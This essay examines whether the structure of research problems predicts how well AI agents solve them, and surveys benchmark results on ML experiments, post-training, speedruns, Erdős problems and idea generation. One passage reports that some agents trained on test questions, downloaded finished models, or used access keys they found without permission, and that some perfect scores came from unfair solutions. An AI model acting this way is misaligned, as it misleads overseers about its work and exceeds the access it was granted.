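# Does the structure of a research problem predict whether AI agents can solve it?

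## What are well-posed, ill-structured and wicked problems, and what would it take for them to predict success?

Scholars in several fields have sorted problems by how precisely people can state them. Some problems, such as solving an equation, have clear starting information, a clear goal and a way to tell whether an answer is right. Others start as a vague concern, and much of the work is deciding what the question is. Mathematicians use the term "well-posed", researchers who study human and machine problem solving use "ill-structured", and planners use "wicked".

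These old labels might now help predict which research problems AI agents can solve. A research agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that runs code, reads sources and carries out many research steps with little or no human help. A laboratory could use such predictions to decide which problems to give to agents. People who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, could use them to estimate how much of their own field agents might take on. A natural guess is that agents will do well on well-posed problems, worse on ill-structured ones and badly on wicked ones. Testing this guess requires evidence, but the three terms need to be defined first.

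### Well-posed problems

The strict sense of "well-posed" comes from the mathematics of physics. In *Four Lectures on Mathematics*, Hadamard (1915) asked what facts one must supply with a partial differential equation (an equation that relates a quantity to its rates of change in several directions) for the problem to be "correctly set". He drew an analogy with algebra, where a sound problem has as many conditions as unknowns. Such a problem has at least one solution but only finitely many, and exactly one if the equations are linear. A problem with more conditions than unknowns generally has no solution.

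Laplace's equation, which describes, among other things, the steady temperature inside a solid body, shows the difference. If the temperature is fixed at every point of the body's surface, exactly one pattern of temperature inside fits. Suppose instead that, on a flat piece of surface, both the temperature and the rate at which it changes perpendicular to the surface are fixed. There is generally no solution unless these data are especially smooth, and even then a tiny change in the data can alter the solution completely. Hadamard concluded that results so easily changed "can have no meaning in their applications".

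A two-dimensional example shows the instability. Let the quantity u be zero along a line, and let its rate of change across the line ripple as sin(ny)/n, where y measures position along the line and n is a whole number. The solution at distance x from the line is u = sin(ny) · sinh(nx)/n². With n = 20, the ripple never exceeds 0.05, yet one unit away from the line the solution reaches about 600,000, whereas without the ripple it would be zero everywhere. A larger n makes the ripple smaller and the solution's peaks higher, so only a perfect measurement can rule out a large error in the solution.

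Later writers fold these points into one definition. Almasy (2007), in *Inverse Problems in Classical and Quantum Physics*, credits Hadamard with the demand that a solution exist, be unique and be stable, where stable means that it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of the three conditions is ill-posed. (In the lectures themselves existence and uniqueness make a problem "correctly set", and stability enters as a separate argument about applications.)

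Problems that are ill-posed in this sense can still be solved. Almasy's thesis is about electrical impedance tomography, which infers the conductivity inside an object from currents and voltages at its surface. The problem is badly ill-posed, and measurement errors easily distort the images. Extra assumptions about the answer, such as smoothness, can restore stability, and the thesis includes a reconstruction from measurements on a volunteer's chest. So the fact that a problem violates Hadamard's conditions is by itself a poor reason to predict that a solver will fail.

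Outside mathematics, people use "well-posed" more loosely. They call a problem well-posed when its statement supplies the givens, the goal and a test for a correct answer. The answer need not be unique or vary smoothly with the givens. From here on, "well-posed" has this looser meaning unless it appears with Hadamard's name.

One research question of this kind concerns image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. Given a classifier and a picture it labels "cat", how large is the smallest change to the pixels that will change the label? The classifier, the picture and the measure of distance are all specified at the start, and the answer is a single number. The question also meets Hadamard's conditions with respect to the picture. As long as some picture gets a different label, the number exists and is unique, and a small change to the picture changes the number by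 no more than the size of that change. If the question is instead *which* differently labelled picture is nearest, the answer may not be unique, because two pictures can be equally close. Neither version is easy to solve for a large classifier, and the definition of a well-posed problem doesn't require it to be.

### Ill-structured problems

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, asked whether the problems that people call ill structured lie beyond artificial intelligence in a way that others do not. He had himself helped to build early chess and problem-solving programs. "Ill structured", he observed, is a leftover category, like "unidentified flying object": it covers whatever fails to be well structured. Any definition therefore has to start from the well-structured problem, and for that he thought a formal definition impossible. He collected six requirements instead,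 and counted a problem as well structured to the extent that it meets some or all of them:

1. There is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical process for applying it.
2. At least one "problem space", a representation of possible situations, can hold the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver may reach or consider on the way.
3. Such a space can also hold the moves, both the legal ones and those that the solver might merely consider.
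4. Any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem fits into one or more such spaces.
5. If the solver acts on the outside world, its representation of what its actions do matches the laws of nature with complete accuracy.
6. All of this takes only practicable amounts of computation and search.

Few problems meet all the requirements. Proving a theorem in formal logic meets the first, because a mechanical checker can verify the proof, but it breaks the fourth if the prover borrows an idea from outside the system, such as an analogy with another proof. In chess, the best move exists in principle but can't be computed in practice, so a program has to maximise a rough estimate of a position's worth, then learn from the opponent's reply how good the estimate was. Simon was willing to call the choice of a single move well structured, but he called the whole game ill structured.

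His main example of an ill-structured problem is designing a house. The client gives the architect a family size, a budget and little else. At the outset there is no test of a good design, the possible materials and shapes are endless, and drawings and models predict the finished building imperfectly. The architect discovers the remaining constraints during the work. When choosing a heating system, for example, the architect gets a target temperature and the heat loss through the walls from memory and handbooks, and this smaller problem becomes quite well structured. More generally, a problem is ill-structured when the solver must work out the goal, the permitted moves or the test for a solution while solving it.

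Much empirical research on AI has this form. For example, a researcher might ask whether a given language model can recognise when someone is testing it. The researcher must decide whether a remark by the model, a change in its behaviour, or some pattern in its internal activity would count as recognition. They must also choose test situations and ordinary ones to compare them with, and consider whether the model is only reacting to a giveaway phrase. After these decisions, part of the question becomes a scored classification task. A surprising score may still lead the researcher to reconsider what counts as recognition.

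Simon did not think ill-structured problems were beyond machines. He argued that a problem's structure depends partly on the solver, that no real boundary separates well-structured from ill-structured problems, and that there was no reason to expect ill-structured problems to need new kinds of mechanisms. Using his category to predict where machines will fail therefore contradicts his own conclusion. He may have been wrong, however. He had in mind programs such as the General Problem Solver, which compared its current state with a goal and looked for operations to reduce the difference.

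### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, argued that the American public had lost patience with planners, educators and other professionals because these professions had mistaken social problems for the kind that scientists and engineers solve. They called most scientific problems "tame". A chemist who analyses an unknown compound, for example, knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Public policy problems have no such clear task or end point, and Rittel and Webber called them "wicked", in the sense of tricky or malignant rather than immoral.

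They list ten properties, of which three matter most for research. The first is that a wicked problem has no definitive formulation. If poverty means low income, its cause might lie in the economy, in schooling or in health, and choosing schooling as the cause already partly determines the remedy. In their words, "The formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" They say the same applies to optimisation, the mathematical search for the best option under a measure of performance. Setting up the range of options and constructing the measure is the wicked part, and very likely matters more than the search that follows.

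A wicked problem also has no stopping rule. A chess player can stop after finding checkmate, but a planner can always look further, and stops because time, money or patience has run out. Finally, a wicked problem has no immediate or ultimate test of a solution, because the solution's consequences spread for years and may turn bad after a promising start. Interested parties will also judge those consequences by different values, and call them better or worse where a chemist would say true or false.

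Other items on the list fit research less well. Rittel and Webber say that every attempt at a wicked problem counts, because nobody can build a freeway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Most researchers can rerun a failed experiment, and Rittel and Webber also say, following Karl Popper, that science does not blame people for hypotheses that others later refute. The full description fits only a few research questions, mostly those that overlap with policy. One example is whose values a widely used AI system should follow. Someone can treat this as a statistical problem of combining preferences, a problem of democratic representation, or a problem of protecting minorities from majorities, and each framing favours a different kind of answer. No finding would show that the inquiry was complete, and the groups affected would still judge the results differently.

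The three categories describe different properties of a problem, and ranking them as easy, hard and hardest requires an assumption that is not in any of the original texts. The rippling-line problem above violates Hadamard's conditions but meets much of Simon's list, since the equation is explicit and anyone can test a proposed solution by substitution. Designing a house is an ill-structured problem but seldom a wicked one, because the project ends and the client moves in. Wicked problems are also ill-structured, since they fail Simon's first requirement, but they add lasting disagreement and irreversible consequences.

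### From description to forecast

All these writers were describing problems for solvers they knew: mathematicians and physicists, city planners, and the programs of the early 1970s. Current research agents are different because they have learned many ready-made formulations from their training text and work inside a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A scaffold can supply structure that the task lacks, for example by telling the agent to write down a success criterion before it runs anything. Even if the categories describe problems well, it takes separate evidence to show that they predict what these agents can do.

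One plausible mechanism behind the forecast is that a test of success lets an agent benefit from repeated attempts. Most well-posed problems come with such a test, which most ill-structured problems lack at first. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, and a reliable test shows it which attempts succeeded. Its chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If it had no test and picked one of the 20 attempts blindly, its chance of success would be 10%.

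But the relevant property in this example is verifiability, which is how easily and reliably someone can check a proposed answer. Verifiability can vary even within a single well-posed question. One run of the classifier on the altered picture is enough to check that a small change makes it label the picture a dog, but checking that no smaller change would do so requires ruling out every picture closer to the original, which may take a lot of computation.

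Task length is another rival explanation. Questions that need formulating tend to take people longer, and long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. Researchers measure the length of task a model can handle by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. If we know that a task would take an expert two days and that the model's horizon is three hours, knowing that the task is also ill-structured may not improve the prediction.

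The experiments usually draw a simpler distinction, between fixed-objective and open-ended tasks. In a fixed-objective task, someone sets the goal and the scoring rule before the agent starts. For example, the agent must make a program run faster without changing its output. In an open-ended task, the agent must decide what to test, what would count as an answer, or both. This distinction is close to the one between well-posed and ill-structured problems, but it describes the task as the experimenter gives it to the agent, and the research question behind the task may have been much vaguer. Simon argued, with some exaggeration, that the world presents only ill-structured problems, and that they become well structured while people prepare them for a solver. In a fixed-objective task, people have finished that preparation before the agent starts.

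### What a fair test needs

To test whether the categories predict success, someone would have to classify the tasks before knowing how the agents did. If Rittel and Webber are right that people often formulate and solve a problem at the same time, a solved problem will look better defined afterwards than it did at the start. Someone who knows the results will therefore tend to classify the successes as well-posed. The people classifying the tasks should see each one only as it stood before work began, and should record their classifications.

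They should also agree with one another more often than chance would explain. Suppose two people sort 100 tasks into well-posed and ill-structured, and each calls 80 of them well-posed. If they sorted at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68 tasks on average (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Agreement on 80 tasks is therefore only 12 more than chance, a little over a third of the possible 32. With agreement that weak, a failed forecast might mean either that the categories do not matter or that nobody can apply them consistently.

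Success must mean the same thing across the categories, which is arguably the hardest condition to meet. A program can score a task with a fixed objective, but human judges usually score open-ended tasks, and nobody knows what pass rate corresponds to a judge's six out of ten. The prediction also becomes circular if an ill-structured problem is defined as one without a stated test and success as passing the stated test, because agents then fail by definition. One way to address both problems is to give human experts the same tasks and have judges compare the work without knowing who produced it. How often the judges prefer the agent's work then measures success in every category, although any biases the judges have will affect the result.

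Comparisons between the categories have to hold task length constant, because length alone can produce the whole effect. Imagine an agent that succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks, whatever their structure. If 90 of 100 well-posed tasks take one hour and the rest take ten, the agent will succeed on 74% of them. If only 30 of 100 ill-structured tasks take one hour, it will succeed on 38%. The categories would seem to predict success, but the 36-point gap comes entirely from task length. Model generation can mislead in the same way. If one team tests a new model on coding tasks and another tested an older model on research ideas, the difference between their results may reflect little more than the models' ages. Differences in scaffolds and compute budgets create the same problem.

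Researchers therefore need to test the rival predictors on the same tasks. They would forecast each result from expert time alone, then from verifiability alone, and check whether adding the problem's category improves the forecast. Small samples will not settle this, because with 20 tasks in each of two categories and success rates near 50%, chance alone produces a gap between the two rates of up to about 31 percentage points in 19 comparisons out of 20.

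The last requirement is to test the rule on new tasks, since a rule fitted to old results may only describe them. Rittel and Webber deny that wicked problems form classes with shared principles of solution, because any new case may have some feature that outweighs all its similarities to earlier ones. Forecasting success rates does not require a shared method, but it does require future cases to resemble past ones in whatever drives success, and wicked problems may not resemble each other in that way.

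No published study seems to have sorted tasks into well-posed, ill-structured and wicked problems and then measured how agents perform on each group, so the evidence comes from proxies. Some researchers rate tasks for messiness, meaning how closely a task resembles untidy real work, and others compare fixed-objective tasks with open-ended ones. Both proxies are closest to Simon's ill-structured problems, but they are imperfect, since a messy task can still have an exact test and an open-ended task can be quite short. Wicked problems have hardly any proxy, because anyone building an evaluation has to choose a measure of performance, and on Rittel and Webber's account, most of what made the problem wicked is gone by the time they have chosen one.

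## How well do agents do when the goal and the score are fixed?

When the goal and scoring rule are fixed in advance, the best agents can now compete with human specialists at designing machine-learning experiments. The strongest result so far comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), which measured part of research taste, the judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known. Its benchmark gives the model a fixed problem, so it tests how the model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them, but not how it chooses a question.

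Jaffe and Sherburn published a sample task, not used in the test, that shows the format. The solver gets about five billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of raw web text in nine languages and must select 500 million of them. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is how well that model predicts unseen text, averaged over the nine languages. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight real tasks secret so that no model can learn them from the web. Those tasks involve similar work, such as training small models and making models resist hostile prompts.

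To separate experiment design from programming, Jaffe and Sherburn had the tested model describe each experiment in words to a second agent, always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote and ran the code. A run ended after 40 hours of computing on one H100, a processor used for training AI models, or 120 hours of elapsed time. They recruited 24 human experts to direct the same coding agent under the same limits. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline.

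The result is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 processor-hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. (Two runs seldom end at the same score, so the comparison uses the worse of the two final scores.) Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because multipliers on individual tasks often differed by orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to how the model would do on a ninth task.

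The compute multiplier measures how soon a model reaches a given score, so a multiplier of 2.3 does not mean a final result 2.3 times as good. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the expert's have doubled only about every 14.6 months since 2023.

Some features of the comparison favoured the humans. The best human attempt at each task was compared with the model's average over six runs, and a human run cost $9,123 on average, including wages, against $282 for Opus 5.5. Jaffe and Sherburn's main caveat is that the task design favoured the model. They built the tasks for easy checking and quick feedback. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and every experiment fits on one processor. Researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and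 Sherburn withheld the measure on four of the tasks, the multipliers of two older Claude models roughly halved, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

### Competitions and model training

Two earlier tests with fixed scores, MLE-bench and RE-Bench, date from 2024. MLE-bench consists of 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. In RE-Bench, agents and human experts work on the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). Agents did better than humans under short time limits and worse under long ones. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, thought in July 2026 that this still described agents well.

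*The FM Agent* (October 2025) reported that FM Agent beat the median human entry in 51.56% of MLE-bench competitions, compared with 48.44% and 44.9% for two rival agents. These results are a year older than TasteVal's, and the median entrant to an open competition is a weaker opponent than the best of several paid specialists.

A harder task is post-training, which turns a raw language model that only continues text into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (March 2026) gave agents a raw model, a target test and ten hours on one H100 GPU to raise the model's score. The agents included Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for versions post-trained by the models' own developers.

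By November 2026 the gap had narrowed. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the raw models, Qwen3-4B, which averaged 4.5% before any post-training. Its developers' version averaged 44.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex tool, raised the raw model to 36.5%, which is 79% of the way to the developers' version, and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%. (The March average covered more than one raw model, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable.) The remaining gap was very uneven, as the scores of the GPT-5.6 Sol agent show:

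| Target test | GPT-5.6 Sol agent | Developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| HealthBench (health conversations) | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 30.5% | 33.3% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 13.6% | 49.2% |

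Every test in the table has a fixed score, but the agent beat the developers on one and reached just over a quarter of their score on another. Some methods that helped agents on PostTrainBench gave them more structure. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that a later system, AutoTrainess, improved results by setting out planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging as explicit workflows.

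Agents can also score well in ways that the score's designers did not intend. In the March tests, agents sometimes trained on the test questions, downloaded a finished model instead of training one, or used access keys they found to generate training data without permission. These shortcuts raise the score without solving the research problem, so a high score counts as success only if someone has checked how the agent got it.

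AIRS-Bench, described in *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), consists of 20 machine-learning tasks from papers that held the best published result. An agent gets the training data, the test inputs and 24 hours on an H200 processor, but no starting code. *AIRA_2* (March 2026) reports the results of an agent system of the same name on each task. All three of the system's runs beat the published record of 0.187 for generating computer code, and the best scored 0.281. None matched the record of 0.611 for retrieving code, where the best run scored 0.577. According to the paper, perfect scores usually came from unfair solutions.

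### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants publish their code, so each can start from the current record. In an April note, METR (2026) counted four recent contributions that the contest credits to AI agents.

In July METR compared what agents and people achieve for the same money. From interviews with two frequent contestants, it estimated that making training 1% faster takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, though it considered this figure highly uncertain. It then started agents from a March 2026 record with a training time of about 86 seconds. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise on retesting, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made small but real improvements.

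METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve equal improvement. Its estimates ranged from zero to $3,000. With $3,000, an agent at the top of this range achieves the same speedup as a person, about 1.2%, and with a larger budget the person achieves more. The Decoder's news report *METR introduces a new metric* compared these sums with an estimated $250,000 of human effort on the contest. It also noted that METR had not tested the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5.

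Those models did much better on another track of the contest, where contestants try to use as few training steps as possible. They may change only the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training, and a few related settings. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models without internet access. The agents began at 3,290 steps, and the lowest human claim, which the contest had not yet accepted, was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the 690-step gap. Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%, while GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, set no valid record.

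These are each model's best results. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued the most promising one. Fable 5's run continued for almost nine days, and had closed only about 41% of the gap after 24 hours. Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, so the order of neighbouring models is unreliable, but chance is very unlikely to explain the 508-step difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

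Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and Prime Intellect attributes most of the difference between them to how they ran their experiments. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad run, or mistook their own programming errors for evidence against it. Stronger ones repeated borderline runs and removed earlier additions that had stopped helping. In the TasteVal transcripts, even strong models were sometimes careless about noise. The best human experts began by measuring how much results vary between identical runs, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point.

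METR's and Prime Intellect's results probably differ partly because their agents started from different points. METR's agents started from a record that people had already worked hard to improve, while Prime Intellect's started well behind the human record. Claude Opus 4.8, which took part in both experiments, made modest gains in METR's and closed 39.4% of the gap in Prime Intellect's. The tracks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that an agent's success depends heavily on how many easy improvements are left.

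### Improving a known method or finding a new one

Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any of its 153 runs, and all the winning ingredients resembled ones already in the literature. An earlier experiment by the company, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), tested more directly whether agents could do without known ideas. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on the optimiser track for about two weeks and could read other contestants' submissions. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both better than the human figure of 2,990. In a separate phase where every idea had to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

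GPT-5.5 also did far worse in August, when it had no internet access and reached only 3,234 steps. The missing submissions may not fully explain the difference, because its best August run lasted about a day, and in May the company's staff had intervened around 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

In a simple model from METR, agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. They find those quickly and then run out, so they beat people at small budgets and lose at large ones. This matches the pattern on RE-Bench, and it would also explain why running an agent twice doesn't double its gains.

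Jaffe and Sherburn looked for inventions in TasteVal by having a language model, Claude Fable 5.0, search the literature and sort 540 final submissions from 18 models into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed an existing recipe, "Composed" ones combined published parts, "Modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "Invented" ones contained a part that did not exist in the literature. None of the submissions counted as Invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Submissions from runs with a compute multiplier of 0.5 or more were mostly Composed.

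The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% counted as Tuned, 72% as Composed and 8% as Modified. TasteVal therefore gives no evidence that people invent new methods while agents only recombine known ones. Forty hours on one processor may leave little time for invention, or a good combination of known parts may be enough to score well.

*MLS-Bench* (May 2026) tests whether agents can create methods that work beyond a single dataset. In each of its 140 tasks, drawn from 12 areas of machine learning, the agent tries to improve one component, such as a training procedure, and may edit nothing else. The new version must perform well against strong human-designed methods in several settings. The paper concludes that current agents were "far from reliably matching" those methods, even when they could see the human baselines and had several chances to revise. Experts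 who read the agents' work found that new mechanisms were rare and often poorly justified.

### Published problems with the solution removed

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, February 2026) gave agents whole research problems that people had recently solved. The problems came from five papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. The researchers removed each paper's own method from its code but kept the data, the scoring program and the earlier methods used for comparison. The agent had to propose ideas, test them and beat the earlier methods, usually within a day on a single processor.

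An agent running GPT-5 beat the supplied methods in 1 of 15 runs. If the runs were independent, this result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 32%. On average, the agent produced a valid result for only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, so it often failed before its ideas could be evaluated.

The one successful run did better than the original paper, an ICML 2025 Spotlight. So the model could sometimes produce a solution of that quality, but not reliably. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that it managed time badly, gave up too early, put too much confidence in weak hypotheses and struggled to coordinate parallel experiments. Its performance stopped improving after about nine hours. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best runs and their usual ones. All three models are considerably older than the leaders in TasteVal, and newer models may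 do better.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has problems that are stated more exactly than any of these, and some have gone unsolved for decades. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released a set of 68 such problems in September 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose them from the open questions that Paul Erdős posed or popularised. According to Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, he picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting, and whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

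Each problem is a statement in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line. The agent has to prove or disprove the statement, and the checking program accepts only a complete proof of exactly that statement. This fully meets Simon's first requirement for a well-structured problem, that there be a definite test and a mechanical way to apply it. Some of Erdős's questions were too loose for such a test and contained several possible questions. For these, Bloom picked the one that best captured the spirit of the problem, so the agents never had to choose.

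In Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), each model had one attempt at each of 68 problems, and Epoch stopped an attempt when it had cost $300 or taken 72 hours of work. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems. It disproved one conjecture for $218 in 15 hours and proved another for $247 in 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

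Two successes against none would be weak evidence on their own that Astra is the stronger model, but in further attempts Astra solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four times out of four. With larger budgets and altered setups, it also solved three other problems at least once each. These extra attempts do not count towards its score, and the computing for all five solutions cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

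Requiring a Lean proof makes the test harder than the mathematics alone, because an agent may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it. When an OpenAI model resolved another Erdős problem, about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that Lean's library did not yet contain.

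Difficulty also matters, as results on easier research problems show. Adamczewski and Bloom describe First Proof, a project in which mathematicians contribute problems they have already solved with short, unpublished proofs. In its second round, four AI systems wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language and expert referees graded them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The difference from 2 in 68 could partly reflect the rules, since First Proof requires no Lean code and counts a problem as solved if any of the four systems succeeds. But the problems also differed in difficulty, since those in First Proof were known to have short solutions, while Bloom had chosen his partly because they seemed so hard.

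### Is a well-posed problem a tractable one?

Here, a problem is tractable if an agent can usually solve it within a realistic budget. A precise statement and a fixed test are not enough to make a problem tractable, or agents would have solved far more of the 68 conjectures. A precise statement does not even guarantee that a solution exists. Adamczewski and Bloom mention that a conjecture could be independent of Lean's axioms, in which case no agent could prove or disprove it.

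How tractable a problem is also depends on the solver, and can change while the problem stays the same. On the NanoGPT optimiser track, every model in the August experiment had the same goal and scoring rule, but results ranged from no valid record to 82% of the way to the human claim. All 68 Erdős problems in the fixed test were open in August 2026. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many in a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. That count includes solutions from outside the test, so it isn't a success rate, but it shows that a low score at the start of September was a poor guide to what would remain unsolved by the end of October.

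The spread also reflects how people chose the tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn accepted a task for TasteVal only if a human expert could do much better than a naive solution within 40 processor-hours, so every task was tractable for people. Bloom, by contrast, looked for problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. An average success rate for "well-posed problems" would depend almost entirely on how many of each kind the sample included.

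Scoring adds to the difference, even though both kinds of task have a fixed goal and a definite test. In TasteVal and the speedrun, a small improvement earns a slightly better score, so the agent can see after each experiment whether it is getting closer. In Lean, a proof that lacks one step earns nothing, and the agent may not know how close it is to finding that step.

None of this refutes the weaker claim that agents do better when the goal and score are fixed than when they must work these out themselves. An agent that proves 3% of stated conjectures might do worse if it first had to decide what to prove. The forecast from section one depends only on this weaker claim, but the claim must hold between tasks of similar length and difficulty. Comparisons among fixed-objective tasks cannot show that it does.

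## How well do agents choose questions, ideas and experiments?

The tasks in the last section specified what the agent should work on and how its result would be scored. Researchers usually have to decide both themselves, and they have no test for whether an idea is good when they choose it. Choosing is therefore an ill-structured problem in Simon's sense, and the lack of a test also makes it hard to measure how well agents choose. Most evaluators have asked experts or other models for their opinion of each idea, and a few have also tried the ideas out.

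### Rating ideas and carrying them out

Two linked studies from Stanford University show how much the method matters. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP, the study of how computers handle human language) each wrote one research idea. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same seven topics, all about better ways to prompt a language model. A model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and 79 researchers wrote 298 blind reviews.

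The reviewers rated the agent's ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. This difference held in three different statistical analyses. The agent's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

The human ideas were probably not the researchers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas, which is close to the middle. The agent generated 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and put forward those it ranked highest.

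In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea from the first study. Of these ideas, 19 came from humans and 24 from AI. The recruits spent an average of 103 hours each carrying them out, and could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Another 58 people then reviewed and scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

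| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points on every measure, while the human ideas lost noticeably only on the overall score. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on all four measures. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas ended up ahead. If each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, the human ideas are significantly better on every measure in the table except novelty. If each idea counts once, which is safer because several people reviewed the same project, none of the final differences is significant.

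One reason for the drop is that reviewers of a proposal do not know whether the method works, and Si and colleagues found that they often assumed it would. Suppose an idea deserves an 8 if it works and a 3 if it fails, and has a 20% chance of working. Its expected score is 4 (0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 3), but a reviewer who assumes success will give it an 8. Now suppose a safer idea deserves a 5 if it works and a 3 if it fails, and has an 80% chance of working. Its expected score is higher, at 4.6, but the same reviewer will give it only a 5.

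Carrying out the ideas also exposed faults that reviewers of the proposals had mostly overlooked, including missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and poor choices of metric. Some plans also turned out to be too ambitious. One AI proposal had excited reviewers because native speakers and cultural experts would rate the results. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then complained that no human had checked the results. Researchers made this kind of substitution in six projects based on AI ideas and none based on human ideas. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the scores for AI ideas still fell significantly more than the scores for human ideas.

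Both studies used a model from 2024, and experts much prefer later models' proposals. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer scientists compare proposals in over 6,000 blind pairings. On a rating scale like the one used in chess, GPT-4o scored 830 and GPT-5.1 scored 1,294. If the scale is the standard one, experts would prefer GPT-5.1's proposal about 94% of the time. The comparison included no human proposals. Nobody carried out the ideas either, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models' ideas would survive testing better.

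### Choosing experiments before the results are known

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did test newer models' ideas, and it also asked the models to say in advance which of their ideas were best. In October 2026, Kanke gave six models seven NLP papers from August and September, recent enough that little follow-up work existed. The models received each paper and its code, but no suggested question or hypothesis. For each paper, a model had to propose five "minimum viable experiments", small tests of whether a direction deserves a larger study. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of several copies. One attempt produced nothing because the model's provider refused the requests, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

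For each experiment, the model also had to name one statistic and a threshold that the statistic would pass if the experiment went as it expected. It then estimated the probability of passing and ranked its five experiments by how worthwhile they were. A separate agent, running either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, tried to carry out each of the 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, on one GPU in at most 45 minutes. The agents delivered results for 412. In ordinary research, nobody finds out what the rejected experiments would have shown, so it is hard to judge whether the choice was good.

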